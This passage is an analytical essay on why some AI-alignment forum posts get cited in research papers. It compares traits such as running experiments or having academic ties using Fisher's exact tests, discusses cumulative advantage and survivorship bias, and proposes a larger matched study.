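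Forum authors treat the two versions differently. One essay on training predictive models names the post by its title and credits "Korbak et al." A later summary on LessWrong covers the paper and recommends the post as additional reading. The titles differ by only one word, "seen" and "viewed", so a careless writer could easily combine the two in one reference.

Academic ties can therefore lower a post's own citation count. An author who knows how to write papers is more likely to produce one, and most researchers will then cite the paper. Authors who never write one leave the post as the only source:

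| Post | Paper version | What researchers cite |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none by nostalgebraist | the post |
| Causal Scrubbing | none | the post |
| Sparse autoencoders | Huben and colleagues, with Sharkey | the post and the paper |
| Grokking | Nanda and colleagues | almost always the paper |
| Goodhart's law | Manheim and Garrabrant | the paper (57 citations by 2022) |
| Bayesian inference | Korbak and colleagues | probably the paper |

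Of the fifteen posts in the 2022 set marked "not found" or "later paper only", at least two, Nanda's on grokking and Korbak's on Bayesian inference, therefore look less influential than their ideas are. Korbak's case is less certain, because an interpretability survey would have little reason to mention either the post or the paper.

Adding a post's citation count to that of its paper version double-counts any paper that cites both. Suppose 60 papers use an idea, of which 5 cite only the post, 50 cite only the paper and 5 cite both. The post has 10 citations and the paper has 55, which add up to 65. A fair total requires going through the citing papers and counting each one once.

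Even that total can overstate a post's influence. Many researchers presumably cite Huben and colleagues for their results on real language models, which go well beyond those in the sparse autoencoder post. But Korbak's post and paper present the same argument, so a citation of either can reasonably count for both.

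## Whether the traits explain the difference

Each of the five traits could help a forum post get cited, but most of the evidence comes from individual posts. Counting how many posts with and without each trait have been cited is a rougher but fairer test, though the 2022 set is too small for the results to settle much.

### Counting each trait

Only two of the seventeen posts have entries in the interpretability survey by Sharkey and colleagues. That is a strict measure, and the survey covers a single subject. A looser measure is whether any research paper lists the post. At least five posts pass:

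- "Causal Scrubbing" and the sparse autoencoder post, which are both in the survey.
- "Simulators", which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, cites on four different pages. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) also cites it.
- The singular value post, which Belrose and colleagues cite. So do two papers on breaking networks into simpler parts, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).
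- The grokking post, which *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists with a visit date of 29 September 2022. The paper version by Nanda and colleagues did not come out until the following January.

The looser measure has its own bias. Most of these papers are about interpretability, and nobody has searched all machine learning papers for the other twelve posts, so some of those posts probably have citations too.

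Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the chance of a split at least this lopsided if a trait made no difference. For experiments and the survey, the counts are:

| | In the survey | Not in the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No experiments | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 2 | 15 | 17 |

If the survey's two entries had been chosen at random from the seventeen posts, the chance that both had experiments would be 6/136, or about 4.4%. There are 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 possible pairs, and the four posts with experiments make up 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 of them.

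The same calculation for every trait, on both measures, gives these results:

| Trait | In the survey: with trait | Without | Chance | In any paper: with trait | Without | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 2 of 7 | 0 of 10 | 15% | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 | 6% |
| Released code | 0 of 2 | 2 of 15 | 100% | 2 of 2 | 3 of 15 | 7% |
| Experiments | 2 of 4 | 0 of 13 | 4.4% | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 | 0.2% |
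| Coined name | 1 of 5 | 1 of 12 | 51% | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 47% |
| Academic ties | 2 of 11 | 0 of 6 | 40% | 4 of 11 | 1 of 6 | 39% |

The code row marks "Causal Scrubbing" as having no released code, which is uncertain. Changing that mark would lower the first chance for code from 100% to 33% and the second from 7% to 1.5%. Experiments do best on both measures, while the results for coined names and academic ties look like luck.

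The test is almost useless on just the nine posts chosen by karma. None of them is in the survey, so the chance is 100% for every trait. On the looser measure, two posts have citations, "Simulators" and the grokking post, and the grokking post is the only one of the nine with experiments. The chance that it would be one of the two is 2 in 9, or 22%, which is unremarkable even though it is the best result experiments could have had with these totals.

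Even the 4.4% for all seventeen posts is weak evidence. Researchers often treat anything below 5% as a sign of more than luck, but testing five traits calls for a stricter limit, usually 1%. If "Mysteries of mode collapse" counted as having experiments, which is defensible, the figure would rise to 7.4%. The test also assumes that there was no special reason to pick either post for the survey, but both posts share authors with it.

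The 0.2% on the looser measure looks more impressive, but it would rise to 2.9% if three of the twelve other posts turned out to have a citation somewhere.

### Traits that come together

The four posts with experiments are also the only four about interpretability, so using that subject as the trait would give the same 4.4%. All four have authors with academic ties, three study language models, and they include both posts with released code. These possible causes occur together (confounding), so the data aren't enough to tell which one matters.

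The usual remedy is a regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. It would fail here because every post in the survey has experiments, so the estimated effect of having experiments would grow without limit. The set also has only two cited posts, or five on the looser measure, while a rough rule of thumb is at least ten per trait, or fifty for the five traits.

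Posts with some of the traits but not others would help more. For example, Evan Hubinger's "A transparency and interpretability tech tree" is a conceptual post that sets out stages of progress in interpretability. It had 148 karma and 32 pingbacks in December 2023. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* cites it on four pages, the same number as it does "Simulators", so an interpretability post without experiments can be useful to a paper. But the later survey by Sharkey and colleagues doesn't cite it, so the results depend on which survey one checks.

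Most of the technical posts in the set have fewer votes because of how the posts were chosen, so the table can't show whether posts with many votes generally get fewer citations.

### A sentence that needs the post

Perhaps the five traits matter only because they make it more likely that some paper will need to cite the post. An experiment provides a result to report, a method provides a procedure to credit, and a coined name provides a term to define, but karma provides none of these.

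This explanation fits the table better than any single trait does. Researchers have to credit "Causal Scrubbing" for its method, but they can cite papers instead of "chinchilla's wild implications" and Korbak's post.

"Simulators" is the only one of the five cited posts that reports no experiments. Papers cite it because they need a source for the idea that a chatbot simulates characters.

The singular value post is a useful check because it has the fewest pingbacks in the set and does not appear in the survey. Like the post, the papers known to cite it are about reading or splitting up a network's weights. A survey of the whole field can leave the post out, but a paper on that narrower subject has a reason to mention it.

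The explanation that papers cite the posts they need can be made to fit any result. Once someone knows whether a post was cited, they can easily think of a sentence that needed it or a better source that papers could use instead. To test the explanation, someone would have to judge how much papers need a post before learning how often they cite it.

Need can't fully explain the difference either. A replication may be just as useful as the original experiment and still go uncited. Researchers can only cite posts they know about, and they are more likely to know about a colleague's post. *Weight-based Decomposition*, for example, grew out of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting in AI safety research, where the singular value post was probably easy to come across.

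### Popular subjects and forgotten failures

Interpretability research grew a great deal after 2022, so far more papers could cite posts about it than posts about slowing AI down. All four interpretability posts have at least one citation on the looser measure, compared with one of the other thirteen posts. On this evidence, a post's subject explains as much of the difference in citations as whether it includes experiments.

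But interpretability became more popular after all four posts on it were published, and only two of them are in the survey, so the subject's popularity doesn't explain the difference. The post on sparse autoencoders may also have contributed to the method's popularity. Huben and colleagues, who cite the post, helped make the method known, although Anthropic's parallel work would probably have made it popular anyway.

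Examples from outside the set, such as the logit lens and SolidGoldMagikarp posts, have a different problem. They show how papers cite forum posts, but they are easy to find because papers cite them. This survivorship bias can make an irrelevant trait look important.

Suppose 400 posts came with a notebook and 20 of them were cited, while 1,600 posts had no notebook and 80 were cited. The rate is 5% in both groups, so posts with notebooks were no more likely to be cited. Someone who remembers only the 20 cited posts with notebooks could easily conclude that notebooks help posts get cited.

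The forums contain many forgotten posts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) reports collecting 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 28,259 from LessWrong by mid-2022, many of them not about AI.

### How early luck can grow

Citations may also attract more citations. Researchers find sources in other papers' reference lists, so a post that already has a few citations is easier to find than an equally good one with none. This is called cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect.

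Derek de Solla Price turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1976. *Topics in social network analysis and network science* (2014) explains that in this model, a new paper cites an existing paper with a probability proportional to the number of citations the existing paper already has. Under this rule, a paper with no citations could never get any, so one version of the model counts a paper's publication as its first citation.

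Suppose two equally good posts, A and B, have no citations, and each new paper on their subject cites exactly one of them. Under Price's rule, a post's chance of being cited is proportional to one plus the number of citations it already has. The first paper is therefore equally likely to cite either post. If it cites A, the second paper has a 2 in 3 chance of citing A, and if that paper does too, the chance for the third is 3 in 4.

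After ten papers, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, at 1 in 11. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9–1, in either direction, is therefore 4 in 11, or 36%. If a coin toss decided each citation instead, the chance would be about 2%.

A small early lead also grows. If A has three citations and B has one, A has four points to B's two and will get two thirds of later citations on average. After another 60 papers, the expected totals are 43 and 21, so A's lead has grown from 2 citations to 22 even though the posts are equally good.

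*The Matthew effect in empirical data* (2014) reports that new citations to papers in *Physical Review Letters* grow in proportion to the number of existing citations raised to the power 0.95. A paper with ten times as many citations as another therefore gets about nine times as many new ones.

That doesn't prove cumulative advantage, however. *Science of science* (2022) points out that the counts could look similar if some papers simply deserved more citations every year. Cumulative advantage also can't be the only mechanism. *Towards a more realistic citation model* (2020) simulated citations with no other mechanism, and the results did not come close to the real distribution.

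Better evidence comes from cases in which a paper gets early attention by accident. Haque and Ginsparg (2009), in *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, studied the daily lists of new papers on arXiv. A typical browser window showed only the first two entries without scrolling. The lists were roughly in order of submission, and the daily deadline was 16:00 US eastern time, so authors who wanted to be near the top of the next list submitted just after the deadline.

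Among 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004, those submitted in the first ten minutes after the deadline had a median of 20 citations by August 2008, compared with 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it. Most of that gap probably reflects authors promoting their best work.

Some papers reached the top of the list by accident, because few people had submitted early that day or because an administrator had removed an earlier paper. Those in the first three places had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. Papers that came first by accident had a median 44% higher than papers lower down. In two branches of particle physics, the corresponding figures were 38% and 71%.

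A single day near the top of the list still made a measurable difference to a paper's citations more than three years later. The study can't show how much of this came from early citations leading to later ones, because some of the additional readers may have cited the paper themselves. Papers that landed near the top by accident also gained a much smaller advantage than self-promoted papers had over the rest, so the papers' own merits probably mattered more than luck.

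*It's Good to be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2015) found something similar in a weekly email that listed economics papers in effectively random order. The first paper listed was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited. Further down the list, position affected views and downloads but not citations, so more readers don't always lead to more citations.

Where a text is published can affect how often it is cited. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (Larivière and Gingras, 2009) compared 4,532 pairs of apparently identical papers published in two different journals. The copies in the journal with more citations per paper averaged 11.9 citations, and their duplicates averaged 6.33. This doesn't test early luck, but it suggests that an argument on a forum could get fewer citations than the same argument in a conference paper.

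The table can't be used to test any of this for forum posts because it doesn't include citation dates. One reference hints at copying. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) lists the sparse autoencoder post as "volume 6, pages 12–13" of the AI Alignment Forum, which has neither volumes nor page numbers. The entry probably came from an index or another reference list. If the same invented page numbers appeared in many papers, that would be good evidence that researchers were copying the reference from one another.

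### A study that could decide

A decisive study would have to start with all the posts, cited or not. It could take every AI post from several years that had more than 50 karma a month after publication, so that later fame doesn't affect the selection. That threshold would be low enough to include the 2022 posts with about 100 karma that Sharkey and colleagues cite.

Next, it would search the reference lists of all arXiv papers for those posts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that this is feasible in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. To find references that language models had invented, they extracted 44 million references from 1,465,145 arXiv preprints dated January 2020 to August 2025. They read the bibliography from the source files for 60.9% of the preprints and used software to recover references from PDFs for the rest. They then looked up each cited title in large databases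 of academic papers.

Their method would need one change, because after the first search they used a language model to discard references that didn't look academic, which would probably remove many of the forum posts. The new study would instead need to search the raw references for each post's title, web address and author, including pseudonyms. It would also have to allow for errors, such as Huben and colleagues dating the 2022 sparse autoencoder post to 2023.

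Researchers now use language models to find sources, which may be increasing the citation advantage of already prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues found signs that papers with invented references also cite more prominent authors in their real references than comparable papers do. A study could check whether its results hold for citations made before 2023.

Two people would then code the traits independently, without seeing votes, pingbacks or citations. A third would code the author's academic ties, because knowing the author's name could influence the other judgements. For each post, a researcher would also write a sentence that a paper might use to cite it, list any better source available at the time, and score how much the paper would need the post. People who know the field will recognise some famous posts, so they should mark these, and the researchers should repeat the analysis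 without them.

The last step would be to compare posts of the same year, topic and similar karma that differ in only one trait. Weissburg and colleagues matched papers on nine characteristics in much the same way. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Each trait helps by itself | In matched pairs, the post with the trait has more citations, even if papers need both posts equally |
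| Papers cite the posts they need | The traits stop predicting citations once the need score is taken into account |
| Some subjects became popular | Most of the differences disappear between posts on the same topic |
| People remember only the successes | Uncited posts have the traits about as often as cited ones |
| Early citations attract more | Posts that got early attention by accident stay ahead of equally useful ones |

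For early attention, the study could use posts published on quiet days, which stay on the front page longer because they have less competition.

The sample would have to be much larger than seventeen. Suppose 6% of posts with a trait get cited, compared with 2% of posts without it. The 2% is about the share of the 99 most linked posts of 2022 that are in the survey. At those rates, the study would need about 370 posts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

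Even a large matched study could miss a shared cause of the traits, such as how much time an author had. Authors could test the effect of the paper format with an experiment. A group with forty finished posts could toss a coin for each one to decide whether to also publish it as a PDF, then compare citations a few years later, counting a paper that cites both versions only once.
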